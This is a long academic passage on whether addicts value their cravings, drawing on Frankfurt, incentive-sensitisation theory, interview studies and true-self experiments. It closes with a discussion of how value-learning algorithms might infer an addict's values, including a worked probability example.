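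People can also want a drug without knowing it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge discuss, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, these users did not know they had a desire to reject, so they could not have formed a second-order volition that settled whether it was their own.

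Robinson and Berridge don't claim that their theory describes everyone who uses drugs. They report that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and they think that many people who use drugs in their twenties and later stop never became strongly sensitised. They also cite evidence that people with alcohol use disorder continue to enjoy alcohol. The theory explains how an addict's craving can outgrow his enjoyment, but we can't assume that he gets no enjoyment.

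Some researchers, including George Koob, think that addicts mainly take drugs to relieve withdrawal and other distress. If so, many addicts would be like the smoker outside the station who smokes only to stop feeling restless. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason. But they reply that if it were the main reason, relieving the distress would end the addiction, and people often relapse when they aren't distressed.

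### Between compulsion and choice

Berridge and the philosopher Richard Holton use this theory to place addiction between irresistible compulsion and ordinary choice. If addicts simply cared too little about the future or misjudged the drug, those who had been through withdrawal should be the least likely to go back to it, since they have already endured the difficulty of stopping and know exactly what the drug does. In fact they are much more likely to take it than people who never started, usually after something reminds them of it.

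But addicts can resist their cravings, as smokers do when they wait until their flight lands. Addicted anaesthetists and airline pilots who face random drug tests, and dismissal if they fail, are very good at quitting, which fits the results of the trials that paid patients for clean samples.

Holton and Berridge therefore place craving somewhere between a desire and an intention. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg weighs this desire against others, and may lose it if he decides that Moscow would be more interesting. We form an intention once we have finished weighing, and it leads to action fairly directly. A craving, like an intention, leads to action unless the person resists it. It also doesn't fade when he concludes that the drug is bad for him. He can resist it through self-control, but this takes effort and most addicts sometimes fail.

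Holton and Berridge explain how someone can relapse while seeing his drug as "nasty, damaging, and worthless in every respect", but they don't show how many such addicts there are. Watson and Scanlon both suspected that they were rare.

Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher, takes a similar view of craving in *Craving and Control* (2023) without relying on a theory about dopamine. He compares a craving to an itch, which is uncomfortable, agitates us into scratching, and is pleasant to relieve. Unlike an itch, a craving is about something, such as coffee, but he thinks that craving coffee "involves no judgement about coffee at all". If he is right, we can infer nothing about an addict's opinion of the drug from his craving. However, someone who craves coffee often also thinks fondly of how it tastes, and it is hard to tell by introspection whether this thought is part of the craving or merely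 accompanies it.

### What thirteen people would pay for an extra dose

Even if a craving involves no judgement, it may change what a person is willing to do for the drug. Badger, Bickel, Giordano and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the experiment.

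Over eight weeks, the participants made real choices between various sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine. They would get the extra dose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Sometimes they chose just before taking their current dose, when they were craving, and sometimes just after it.

| When they chose | When they would get the extra dose | Median value of the extra dose |
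|---|---|---|
| Just after a dose, not craving | In five days | $35 |
| Just before a dose, craving | In five days | $60 |
| While craving | Immediately | $75 |

The first two rows concern the same medicine on the same future day, so the $25 difference comes from how the participants felt when they chose. The researchers concluded that addicts who aren't craving underestimate how much they will want the drug when they are, rather than that craving distorts judgement. The participants were going to be deprived again in five days, so those who were already craving probably had a better idea of what they would want. Watson's cool moment may therefore be a good time to ask an addict what is worthwhile, but not how he will feel when he is next deprived.

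The experiment measured what people would give up for a dose, not whether they approved of their craving. Someone can give up more for relief while wishing he didn't need it. The participants were also taking buprenorphine to stay off heroin, so even if they gave up a lot for it, that wouldn't show that they had stopped rejecting heroin. The experiment supports the claim that an addict's choices change with his craving, but it leaves open whether his rejection of the craving changes too.

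Delay can also change a person's choices. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues point out that someone who chooses to abstain may use drugs later the same day, because the drug is by then within reach while the benefits of abstaining are still distant and vague. They note that people dependent on opioids or cigarettes discount delayed rewards more than similar people who don't use drugs.

### A change of mind on the way to the drug

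Neil Levy (2018), writing in *Addiction*, thinks that an addict's judgement about whether to take the drug often shifts. Some people sincerely resolve to stop and act on it, perhaps by moving house, avoiding their friends or paying for treatment, yet still lapse. An impulse might explain why such a person accepts a drink she is offered. But many lapses take hours or days of preparation, such as finding money, locating a dealer and inventing a story for the family. Levy thinks the best explanation is that by this time the person judges that she ought to take the drug on this occasion.

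Suppose a woman who stopped using a year ago runs into a friend she used to take drugs with. On Levy's account, her dopamine system responds as if the world had turned out better than expected. She is unaware of this and feels that it would be fun to spend the evening together. The friend takes her to a bar where they used to buy drugs, which sets off the same response, and by ten o'clock she thinks that just this once won't hurt. Levy calls this the "garden path" to consumption, because each step seems innocent until the last.

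An addict's resolution to abstain may not stop her from using, because resolutions have unstated exceptions. Someone who has resolved to run every morning can reasonably stay at home if his partner is ill. In the same way, the addict may tell herself that she has had an especially stressful day, or that refusing would hurt a friend's feelings. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Neil Levy on Addiction* (2014), a summary of a seminar Levy gave in Oxford, addicts lack control over how they form their beliefs but act rationally on the beliefs they have at the time.

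At ten o'clock the woman is briefly willing, in the sense that she takes the drug because she thinks it best. But she is very different from Frankfurt's willing addict, who would try to revive his craving if it faded. She excuses taking the drug as an exception to her resolution, which she wouldn't need to do if she had abandoned the resolution altogether.

Levy's argument from planning is weaker than it looks. Robinson and Berridge also emphasise how ingeniously addicts find money and drugs, but they take it as evidence of intense wanting. People can plan carefully to do something they think is a mistake, as some do when they arrange an affair. An addict's planning shows that she intends to take the drug, but we need further evidence that she thinks she should.

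Levy also disagrees with Holton and Berridge about what dopamine does. Levy thinks it helps to update a person's picture of the world, so a disturbance of the dopamine system can alter her beliefs. He cites experiments in which a brain region that receives dopamine signals became more active when people's expectations proved wrong, even though the task had nothing to do with reward. Holton and Berridge think dopamine produces desires directly, without changing beliefs. They reply to theories like Levy's that animals can learn without dopamine. Rats that have lost nearly all of it still learn to dislike a sweet taste that has made them ill.

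Levy acknowledges that the evidence isn't settled. Some studies found that drug cues produce dopamine responses no larger than cues for other rewards do. If that is generally true, he says, addicts change their minds just as anyone does whose willpower fails, and we need another explanation of what is special about addiction.

The Brains Blog's *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making* (2026) describes a third possibility. The addict deliberates and has positive reasons for using the drug, but her considered judgement about the reasons against it may stay in the background when she decides. If a sister telephoned the woman in the bar, on Levy's account the woman would explain why tonight was different, whereas on the attention account she might agree at once that she shouldn't be there. Asking people at that moment would be a poor way to find out which account is right,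 because the question itself would draw their attention to the reasons against.

### What addicts say about themselves

Interviews give a better idea of the attitudes that addicts report over longer periods. For *Strong-willed but not successful*, Snoek, Levy and Kennett (2016) interviewed 69 people dependent on opioids, alcohol or methamphetamine over three years. Most described themselves as very strong-willed, and the researchers concluded that strategies for avoiding temptation matter more to recovery than willpower does. *Addiction and self-control* (Snoek 2020), which appears to cover the same group, says that researchers interviewed them four times about their goals and the obstacles to them. These people don't sound much like Frankfurt's helpless bystander, though they may still have rejected their cravings as firmly as he does.

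Other addicts describe sincere resolutions they didn't keep. In *Release from incarceration, relapse to opioid use*, former prisoners recalled feeling ready to stop after earlier releases, and then relapsing. This fits Levy's account, but it would also fit a man who thought all along that he was making a mistake.

Many addicts report mixed feelings. *A Life More Ordinary* draws on interviews with 30 people in long-term recovery, and lists ambivalence, along with craving and paranoia, among the extreme barriers to ending their use. The two addicts McConnell quotes are similarly ambivalent, and one of them loves using but hates what comes with it. In *Systemic and individual factors in the buprenorphine treatment-seeking process*, patients described a turning point when they became "sick and tired of being sick and tired" or realised that opioids no longer helped them cope. This suggests that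 the drug had once helped them, and that some rejected it only after it stopped helping.

People tend to describe their past as neater than it was, especially after years in treatment programmes that teach a particular story of addiction. So these interviews are better evidence that an attitude exists than of exactly when someone held it.

### Identifying as an addict

Frankfurt uses "identification" for a person's relation to a desire, which is different from identifying *as* an addict. A man who tells an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting that he is an alcoholic identifies as one, often as part of trying to resist drink. *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine* (Pickard 2026) distinguishes using drugs from being addicted to them, and both from identifying as an addict.

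The philosopher Hanna Pickard thinks that identifying as an addict helps to explain why people continue to use drugs. *Addiction, Identity, and Disempowerment* summarises her argument that being an addict can be a social identity that gives a person's life purpose and structure, and that taking drugs is valuable to her as a way of sustaining it. A woman whose friends, daily routine and reputation all depend on heroin would lose much more than the drug if she stopped. She might not especially like heroin, and might not want to be moved by her craving, but still have a reason to take it. That reason doesn't show that she values the drug for its own sake, just as someone who goes to church mainly for the company may not value the sermons.

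If people freely choose drugs for the sake of an identity they value, we still need to explain why addiction so often leaves them feeling powerless. In *The Importance of Self-Narration in Recovery from Addiction*, McConnell and Snoek (2018) use interviews to offer part of an answer. People come to identify strongly with the parts of their life story that others keep confirming. If everybody treats a man as a junkie for long enough, he may find it implausible that he could be anything else. Recovery then feels alien to him, and he may prefer to keep living out a story he thinks badly of because it still seems to be his own.

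Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, McConnell and Snoek's addicts may feel at home with the drug and like impostors when sober, although they have a low opinion of the life they lead. This is a problem for anyone who treats a feeling of alienation as a sign of what a person rejects. A counsellor who asked these addicts which life felt more like their own would learn what they were used to, which may not be what they value.

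### Recovery without treatment

Most people in these interviews were still struggling with addiction or had found it hard to stop, so they may not be typical addicts. The psychologist Gene Heyman, cited by Levy and by Holton and Berridge, used national population surveys, which include people who never see a doctor about their addiction. He found that most addicts stop by their mid-thirties, often with very little help. He also argued that most of those who don't stop have other psychiatric illnesses.

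*Strategies to maintain recovery from alcohol problems during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a national survey of American adults who had recovered from alcohol problems. Most had done so without treatment or support groups. The survey doesn't measure the recovery rate, since it covered only people who had already recovered, but it shows that people who recovered on their own are easy to find.

These results suggest that Frankfurt's addict, who tries everything and always fails, is unusual. They are much weaker evidence of how people felt before they stopped. A man who gives up drinking when his daughter is born may have hated his drinking for ten years or been happy with it until that week. Either way, he would count as someone who recovered without treatment.

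### Five attitudes to a craving

Real addicts seem to have at least five attitudes to their cravings. None of the studies measures how common each is, and the same person could easily have several over a ten-year addiction.

| Type | Attitude | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily unwilling | Rejects the craving before, during and after taking the drug | Good that many addicts sincerely reject their craving, since some pay for help against it. Weak on whether they still reject it while taking the drug. |
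| Shifting | Rejects the craving most of the time, but thinks the drug worth taking when the moment comes | Good that craving changes what people will pay for a dose, though from a small experiment. Indirect on whether their judgement changes. |
| Ambivalent | Sees real good in the drug and strong reasons against it at the same time | Good that such people exist, because addicts in several interview studies describe themselves this way. |
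| Resigned | Thinks badly of the life, but can no longer imagine another | Fair, though it depends on how researchers interpreted their interviews. |
| Willing | Approves of being moved by the craving | Weak. Some addicts love their drug, but that isn't the same as wanting to crave it. |

The steadily unwilling addict is particularly hard to distinguish from the shifting one, because both say the same things in a clinic and both sometimes relapse. They would differ only in what they thought just before they took the drug, and people's memories of that are unreliable.

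The weak evidence for the willing addict may partly reflect where researchers look, since someone happy with his addiction has little reason to go to a clinic. The closest real example may be some addicts Levy mentions in passing, who seem to go through withdrawal on purpose to lower their tolerance, so that a smaller dose will have the same effect. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, they go to some trouble to keep their addiction going. But they are trying to restore the effect of the drug, and they might be glad to have that effect without the craving.

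## Whether intuitions about the addicts depend on what people think of drugs

Most readers feel that the unwilling addict's craving is not really his, and philosophers who use his case to support their theories count this reaction as evidence. Frankfurt explains it by the addict's second-order volition, and Watson by his judgement that the drug isn't worth taking. But nearly all these readers also think that heroin is a bad thing to want. If that opinion produces the reaction, we would feel that the craving was not really his whatever he thought of it, and we could learn nothing about second-order volitions from his case.

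Philosophers and psychologists have tested this possibility by giving people short stories and asking which of a character's attitudes belong to his "true self", the person he is deep down.

### A man at odds with his sexual feelings

*Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) argues that people tend to think everyone's true self is good, and that they decide what is good by their own values. In one experiment from *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), some participants read about a man who strongly desired to sleep with other men but had concluded, on reflection, that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexual behaviour but had concluded that it was perfectly acceptable. The researchers asked both groups whether the man's belief was part of his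 true self.

Liberals tended to say that the tolerant belief was part of the man's true self and the disapproving belief was not, while conservatives tended to say the reverse. Neither pattern fits the view that people are their considered judgements, which would count both beliefs as part of the true self, or the view that they are their unreflective feelings, which would count neither. The man who disapproves of his own desire is much like the unwilling addict, with sex in place of heroin, and liberals and conservatives disagreed about his true self after reading the same facts about his mind.

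The same paper includes two experiments about people who had changed, for example by becoming an alcoholic or ceasing to be one. Lee and Feldman's *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* repeated them with 803 Americans and confirmed both results. Participants were more likely to attribute good changes than bad ones to the person's true self. Good changes averaged 68.4 on a 100-point scale and bad ones 54.9, according to Lee and Feldman's *Reply to decision letter #372*. The match between a change and the participant's politics mattered far more than in the original experiments. Partial eta squared runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in answers goes with a given factor. For this match it was 0.35, compared with 0.04 in 2014.

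Lee and Feldman left out the experiment about the conflicted man because it involved religion, a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States. The best-confirmed results therefore come from stories about change rather than stories in which someone rejects one of his own desires.

### What people say that Jim values

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe directly tested people's judgements about valuing, using stories from an earlier study by Knobe and Roedder. Each of 54 undergraduates read one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality, like most people around him, but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he lives among racists and agrees with them, but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. In both stories he wishes he could stop feeling the pull, so on Lewis's definition he doesn't value what it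 draws him towards.

The students rated their agreement with the statement that, despite his conscious beliefs, Jim "actually values" discrimination, or equality, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 6.6 for discrimination and 4.4 for equality. So they fairly clearly denied that the first Jim valued discrimination, as Lewis would have, but were close to undecided about whether the second valued equality. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that the students confidently rejected Lewis's view.

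The researchers think that beliefs about the true self explain the difference. Statistically, the students' ratings of Jim's true self accounted for it, while their ratings of his feelings and beliefs did not. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants that a character was good or evil at his core. This affected judgements of happiness and blame more than judgements of what he valued, which changed by only a tenth of a standard deviation. People's moral opinions evidently influence what they say someone values, but it is less certain that beliefs about the true self are the reason.

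Another of their experiments asked 327 participants about the second-order desires of people who did something good or bad, either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse. In one story, a man gives his only jacket to a homeless man, and in another, a man smashes the window of a car parked too close to his. Participants thought that the impulsive characters had wanted their impulses less than the deliberate ones had, whether the act was good or bad. But they thought impulsiveness made bad acts less expressive of the true self and made almost no difference for good acts. These results are hard to explain if people work out someone's true self from his second-order desires.

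### Three versions of Sandra

Knobe (2024) applies these findings to heroin in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog. He describes a woman called Sandra in three conflicts.

| What Sandra feels drawn towards | What she thinks on reflection | What most people see as her true self, according to Knobe |
|---|---|---|
| Taking heroin | She wishes she didn't crave it and could live differently | The wish to be free of the craving |
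| Avoiding heroin, which repels her | She wishes she could use it like her friends, to fit in | The aversion |
| Studying subject A, which she reads about at night | She ought to concentrate on subject B | The urge to study A |

A hierarchical theory implies that Sandra's reflection shows what she values in all three cases. Knobe thinks people agree only in the first case, and that they do so because they think heroin is bad. He introduces the third case because few of us have an opinion about which subject she should study, so our opinions can't influence the answer.

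Knobe's argument is an example of debunking, which explains a belief in a way that removes our reason to trust it. The intuition about the unwilling addict supports the hierarchical theory only if we have it because he rejects his craving. If we have it because we think badly of heroin, the theory might still be true, but we would lose a famous reason for believing it. Knobe suggests that philosophers mistook the source of the intuition because the desires people reject are usually ones that others also think are bad.

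Knobe aims the argument at any theory that relies on the person's rejection of her desire, including Watson's. The argument also weakens the best-known objection to those theories, the case of Huckleberry Finn. We credit Huck with his sympathy and not with his judgement, but that may be because we think his sympathy is good and his judgement terrible.

The second case isn't a fair reversal of the first, because Sandra wants to lose her aversion only to fit in, and nothing in the story implies that she thinks well of heroin. Watson would say that she doesn't value it, and a follower of Lewis who counts only intrinsic second-order desires would agree. The third case avoids this problem, but Knobe gives no figures for it. In the story, Sandra also sits up at night with her books, which on Sripada's theory would be evidence that she cares about subject A.

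### Endorsement and goodness in the same experiment

*Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) reports six online experiments with 3,620 Americans on how people think addiction changes a person. In the first, participants read about a 27-year-old man who had either become addicted to drugs or recovered from an addiction, and rated from 0 to 100 how far he had become a different person. The average rating was 74 for becoming addicted and 65 for recovering. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more people, the averages were 71 and 67, a difference that could be due to chance.

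These stories didn't mention whether the man had become a better or worse person. The results were clearer when the researchers described changes in how responsible he was and how reliable a friend he was. In the fourth experiment, 1,178 people read about characters who started or stopped taking either a recreational drug or a medicine. Characters who became worse people after starting the recreational drug scored 81 for distance from their true selves, and those who became better people after stopping it scored 27. For the medicine, those who became worse after stopping scored 64, and those who became better after starting scored 38.

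In the fifth experiment, an illegal drug sometimes made the man a better person and a medicine sometimes made him worse. Participants thought he was closer to his true self if he had improved, and whether an illegal drug or a medicine had improved him made no significant difference. So people's opinion of the drug may matter less than Knobe's example suggests, and they seem to respond mainly to how it changes someone's character.

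The sixth experiment tested Frankfurt's account against the idea that people see the true self as good. A medicine made the man better or worse, and he either had or had not wanted to become that sort of person beforehand. The table gives the 636 participants' average ratings.

| | How far he is a different person | How far he is from his true self |
|---|---|---|
| He became better | 76.3 | 55.2 |
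| He became worse | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| He had wanted to change in that way | 75.8 | 59.2 |
| He had not wanted to | 79.7 | 73.5 |

Earp and colleagues emphasise that goodness had three times the effect of endorsement on judgements about the true self, with a partial eta squared of 0.21 compared with 0.07. In points on the scale, the ratio is less than two to one, 26 against 14. Both factors had small and about equal effects on judgements about whether he was a different person.

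Knobe's claim that the intuition has nothing to do with whether the agent rejects her desire is therefore too strong, at least for judgements of this kind. However, the man in this experiment had a wish about what sort of person to be before he took the medicine, and he wasn't resisting a craving. A closer test would ask participants about Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts, then replace heroin with something the participants approve of.

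### Replies to the debunking argument

Frankfurt's defenders can reply that if our low opinion of heroin were the whole explanation, the willing addict's craving would seem just as alien as the unwilling addict's, and to most readers it doesn't. The sixth experiment supports this reply. Participants saw the man as closer to his true self when he endorsed a change, and the effect was about as large for bad changes as for good ones.

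Knobe's side can reply that when people are told an addict is delighted with his craving, they may suspect that he secretly wants to stop. In another experiment by Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, participants read about people who were thoroughly satisfied with bad lives, such as a nurse who poisons patients. Participants still tended to agree that deep down these people felt very differently about their lives, with an average rating of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people who were satisfied with good lives. If people have a similar suspicion about the addict, they are judging a different addict from the one in the story, and their answers are a poor test of either theory.

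Observers may also use goodness as a clue to what someone would endorse if he thought harder. Earp and colleagues note that people usually identify with the good parts of their character and resist the bad ones. A student might think that the Jim who lives among racists would give up his racism after more reflection, and conclude that he already values equality. Endorsement would then still matter to the student, but the student would be considering what Jim would endorse on reflection rather than what he endorses now. The researchers asked about Jim's present beliefs, so we can't tell from their results whether the students reasoned this way.

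A more general reply is that the theories are about which attitudes have authority, whereas the experiments are about how people ordinarily use an idea. Knobe says that he wants to understand the ordinary idea of the true self. Bratman argues that policies have authority because they hold a person's life together over time, and we can assess that argument without intuitions about heroin. If he is right, most people's way of sorting desires may be mistaken.

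This reply works better for some theories than for others. Frankfurt and Bratman can say that they are explaining self-government, which ordinary people may misjudge. Lewis was trying to say what it is to value something, and ordinary people use the word "value" competently, so their judgements about Jim matter more to his theory. Anyone who gives this reply also has to stop citing the unwilling addict as proof and rely on arguments like Bratman's, which have problems of their own.

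The results may also depend on the wording. Whether a man is a different person, whether he has moved away from his true self, and what he values are three different questions. In the sixth experiment, endorsement mattered as much as goodness for one of these questions and much less for another. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* reports that even people with a low opinion of humanity tend to see the true self as good. But Strohminger acknowledges in *Nina Strohminger's response* that several critics have questioned whether the idea of a true self applies across cultures.

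### Asking observers which desire is the real one

Suppose a clinic wants to know what a heroin patient really values, and asks his relatives which of his desires reflects who he really is. They all choose his desire to stop. Their agreement is weak evidence if it comes from their shared opinion of heroin, because they would then have given much the same answer about a man who loved the drug. If the drug were cannabis, his churchgoing sister might say that the real him wants to stop, and the friends he plays music with might say the opposite. Since they all know him equally well, their disagreement would reflect their opinions of cannabis.

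A patient's own judgment about which self is real may also depend on what he thinks of drugs. If he thinks heroin is wicked, he may call his sober self the real one for that reason, without having considered which life he cares about. Earp and colleagues suggest that clinics could present treatment as a way of finding one's true self, and some clinics already advertise it that way. This may well help people stop using drugs. But if a patient learned to talk that way from his clinic, his saying that the drug "isn't really me" is weaker evidence of what he values.

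Relatives can still give the clinic useful information if it asks about something other than what the patient values. The students who disagreed about what the two Jims valued gave almost the same ratings of the Jims' feelings and beliefs. So the clinic could ask the patient's sister what he says about the drug on a quiet Sunday, what he does when his wages arrive, and whether he has ever gone out of his way to avoid his dealer.

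## What a value learner can infer when a person repudiates a craving

Once the clinic has the sister's answers, somebody still has to work out from them what the patient values. Computer scientists call this problem value learning. A value learner is a system that infers people's values from what they do and say, in order to act on those values. The programs that choose which posts or films to show us already do this crudely. Many researchers hope that more capable systems will learn people's aims in a similar way, because those aims are hard to write down in full. Since a value learner can't observe values directly, it needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how a person's values produce what that person does and says.

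Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts are a hard test for any observation model. Their craving is irresistible, so each dose is equally likely whether or not the man values the drug, and a learner can't tell the two men apart however many doses it observes. Real cravings are usually resistible, so a real unwilling addict may abstain slightly more often than a willing one. That small difference is the only evidence about his values that a learner can get from watching his drug use.

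### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle what someone values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty goes far beyond addiction. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner represents all his reasoning, habits and biases, and turns the reward function into behaviour. Their learner is given what the person would do in every possible situation, which no real learner could have. It only has to infer the reward function and planner that produce this behaviour.

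It can't, because for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, since we can always choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is. Suppose a man takes a drug most days, once paid for treatment, and says he wishes he didn't want the drug. All these explanations fit him perfectly:

- He is fully rational, and at each moment he values exactly what he does at that moment.
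- He values nothing, and his planner makes him behave this way regardless.
- He hates everything he does, and his planner reliably picks whatever he wants least.
- He values sobriety, and his craving often defeats him.

More observation can't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Asking the man doesn't help either, because his answer is also behaviour. For example, if he is fully rational and values whatever he does, then he also values saying that he wishes he didn't want the drug.

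When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for inferring values from behaviour. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits must be able to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three silly explanations are hardly longer than that, since a few lines of code turn the description into any of them. The sensible explanation also has to include how much stress, payday or an old friend affects the man. And an explanation on which he values sobriety and pursues it badly is about as long as one on which he values the opposite but acts as if his values were reversed.

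They proved that the silly explanations are short, assuming a programming language in which it takes little code to flip a sign or pick the highest score. They argued, but didn't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, citing the many biases that psychologists have measured and people's disagreements about what counts as rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann reconcile their result with the fact that people often judge correctly what their friends want. They argue that people must share normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can learn these assumptions from observation alone. They also doubt that a learner can adopt a person's own view of his rationality, because that view changes with his history and with how the question is phrased. A learner therefore makes a normative assumption whether it relies on the addict's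 account of his craving or on his purchases.

Looking inside the person's head would help only up to a point. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the procedure in her brain might be able to tell which, but only if they knew what its parts stood for. Robinson and Berridge's work on wanting and liking also examines what happens inside the addict, but a learner with their measurements would still have to assume that liking, not wanting, shows what the addict values.

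Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a learner that can change the person it is learning from, by manipulative advertising or, in an extreme case, by injecting him with a drug. Afterwards he may seek the drug out. He may have new values, or he may still have his old ones, overridden by the injection. Both explanations fit everything he does. They think a sensible learner would assign a very low probability to the new values, but might still give him the injection if the new wants were easy enough to satisfy.

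### Three observation models

The simplest observation model treats every choice as a preference, apart from some random error. Researchers use it in inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from observed behaviour. In the usual version, the chance that someone picks an option rises steeply with its reward:

**P(use) = e^(β × U) ÷ (e^(β × U) + e^(β × A))**

Here U is the reward of using the drug, A is the reward of abstaining, e is a constant of about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, he chooses at random, and if it is very large, he almost never picks the worse option. On this model, a man who values abstaining more than using never takes the drug more than half the time, however unreliable he is. The model therefore can't represent someone who takes it nine days out of ten but values abstaining more. Like Caplan,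 a learner using this model would interpret those days as a preference for the drug.

*A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that most recommenders, in industry and in universities, infer preferences almost exclusively from behaviour such as clicks, views and purchases. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), this behaviour disproportionately reflects fast, emotional reactions.

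In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that people already choose well, and study a person who starts out choosing badly and improves with practice. Depending on the setting, they either prove guarantees for methods of inferring what he wants or show that no guarantee is possible. Their model might suit a man who hasn't been sober since he was fifteen and is still finding out what sober evenings are like, but it suits the unwilling addict badly, because practice doesn't bring his behaviour closer to what he values. The longer he kept using, the more strongly a learner designed for people who improve would infer that he wants the drug.

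In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and point out that a model could predict his behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values. Their learner allows for a particular way that people deviate from their preferences, called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over later ones. If a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts for about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for about $3.23, so a month ahead the same person prefers to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

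In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner that allows for discounting can explain Beth's detour by supposing that she values the café and doesn't trust herself near doughnuts. The same reasoning can explain why the rickshaw drivers in Schilbach's experiment gave up money for an incentive to stay sober.

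Evans and colleagues gave the learner, which allowed for discounting, three trips by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by the long route. It put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A learner that didn't allow for discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the detour as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. Evans and colleagues used these human judgements as their standard of accuracy, but they say the field needs alternatives. The experiments on the true self suggest one reason, which is that people who think vegetables are better for you than doughnuts may say a stranger prefers the café because they approve of it themselves.

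Evans and colleagues also need a normative assumption. They treat what a person wants when a reward is still far off as what she values, and the extra pull of a nearby reward as a distortion. This is close to Watson's appeal to what a person judges in a cool moment, and it is open to the same doubts. If an addict's judgement shifted on his way to the dealer, they would still take him to value whatever he had wanted that morning.

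Neither of these models accounts for what an addict says. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes this possible by treating a statement as another kind of choice. When a person pushes a robot's arm away, switches it off or tells it to avoid the rug, she picks one of several things she could have done, each of which corresponds to some way for the robot to behave. The learner can then apply the formula above to those options. For example, if she tells the robot, "Do not go into the water," it could obey by never moving again, but she would have asked for that if she had wanted it, so the learner can infer that she probably doesn't.

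To interpret "I wish I didn't want it", a learner has to know what else the addict could have said. To a friend, he could have said that he loves the drug, complained about the price or changed the subject. He has much less choice in front of a magistrate, so the sentence is better evidence that he objects to his craving when he says it to the friend. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of signal a person chooses can also be informative. If an addict gives his sister his wages to look after when he could have just complained about his craving, that suggests how strongly he objects to it.

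A learner can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues note that this is valid only if, given the person's values, knowing one signal doesn't help predict the others. They also warn that a learner with a mistaken model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a learner starts with even odds that a man values his drug. In this invented example, he uses it on any given day with probability 0.95 if he values it and 0.90 if he doesn't. Each day of use multiplies the odds that he values it by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. After ten independent days of use, the odds are about 1.72 to 1, a probability of 0.63.

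If the learner instead counted every choice as a preference, it would assume that a man who didn't value the drug would use it at most half the time. After the same ten days, it would then assign a probability of at least 99.8% to his valuing the drug.

A day without the drug is much more informative than a day of use. It has a probability of 0.05 if he values the drug and 0.10 if he doesn't, so it doubles the odds that he doesn't. About thirteen days of use would cancel this out.

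The man now says, "I wish I didn't want it." Suppose he would say this with probability 0.8 if he doesn't value the drug and 0.3 if he does. A man who values the drug might say it because he minds the price, for example. He has more reason to say it to a judge, so the 0.3 might rise to 0.7. Now suppose the man makes a costly commitment, such as paying a deposit that he will lose if he uses, which he would do with probability 0.5 if he doesn't value the drug and 0.05 if he does.

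| What the learner has observed | Chance of the latest observation if he values the drug | Chance if he doesn't | Probability that he doesn't value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Ten uses | 0.95 each | 0.90 each | 0.37 |
| Ten uses, then the statement to a friend | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Ten uses, then the statement to a judge | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Ten uses, the statement to a friend, then the commitment | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
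| Ten uses, the statement to a judge, then the commitment | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The commitment matters more than anything else in the table, and it nearly makes up for the pressure on the statement. But this is true only if nobody pressured him to make the commitment. If the judge would also reward the commitment, raising 0.05 to 0.3, the last figure would fall from 0.87 to 0.53.

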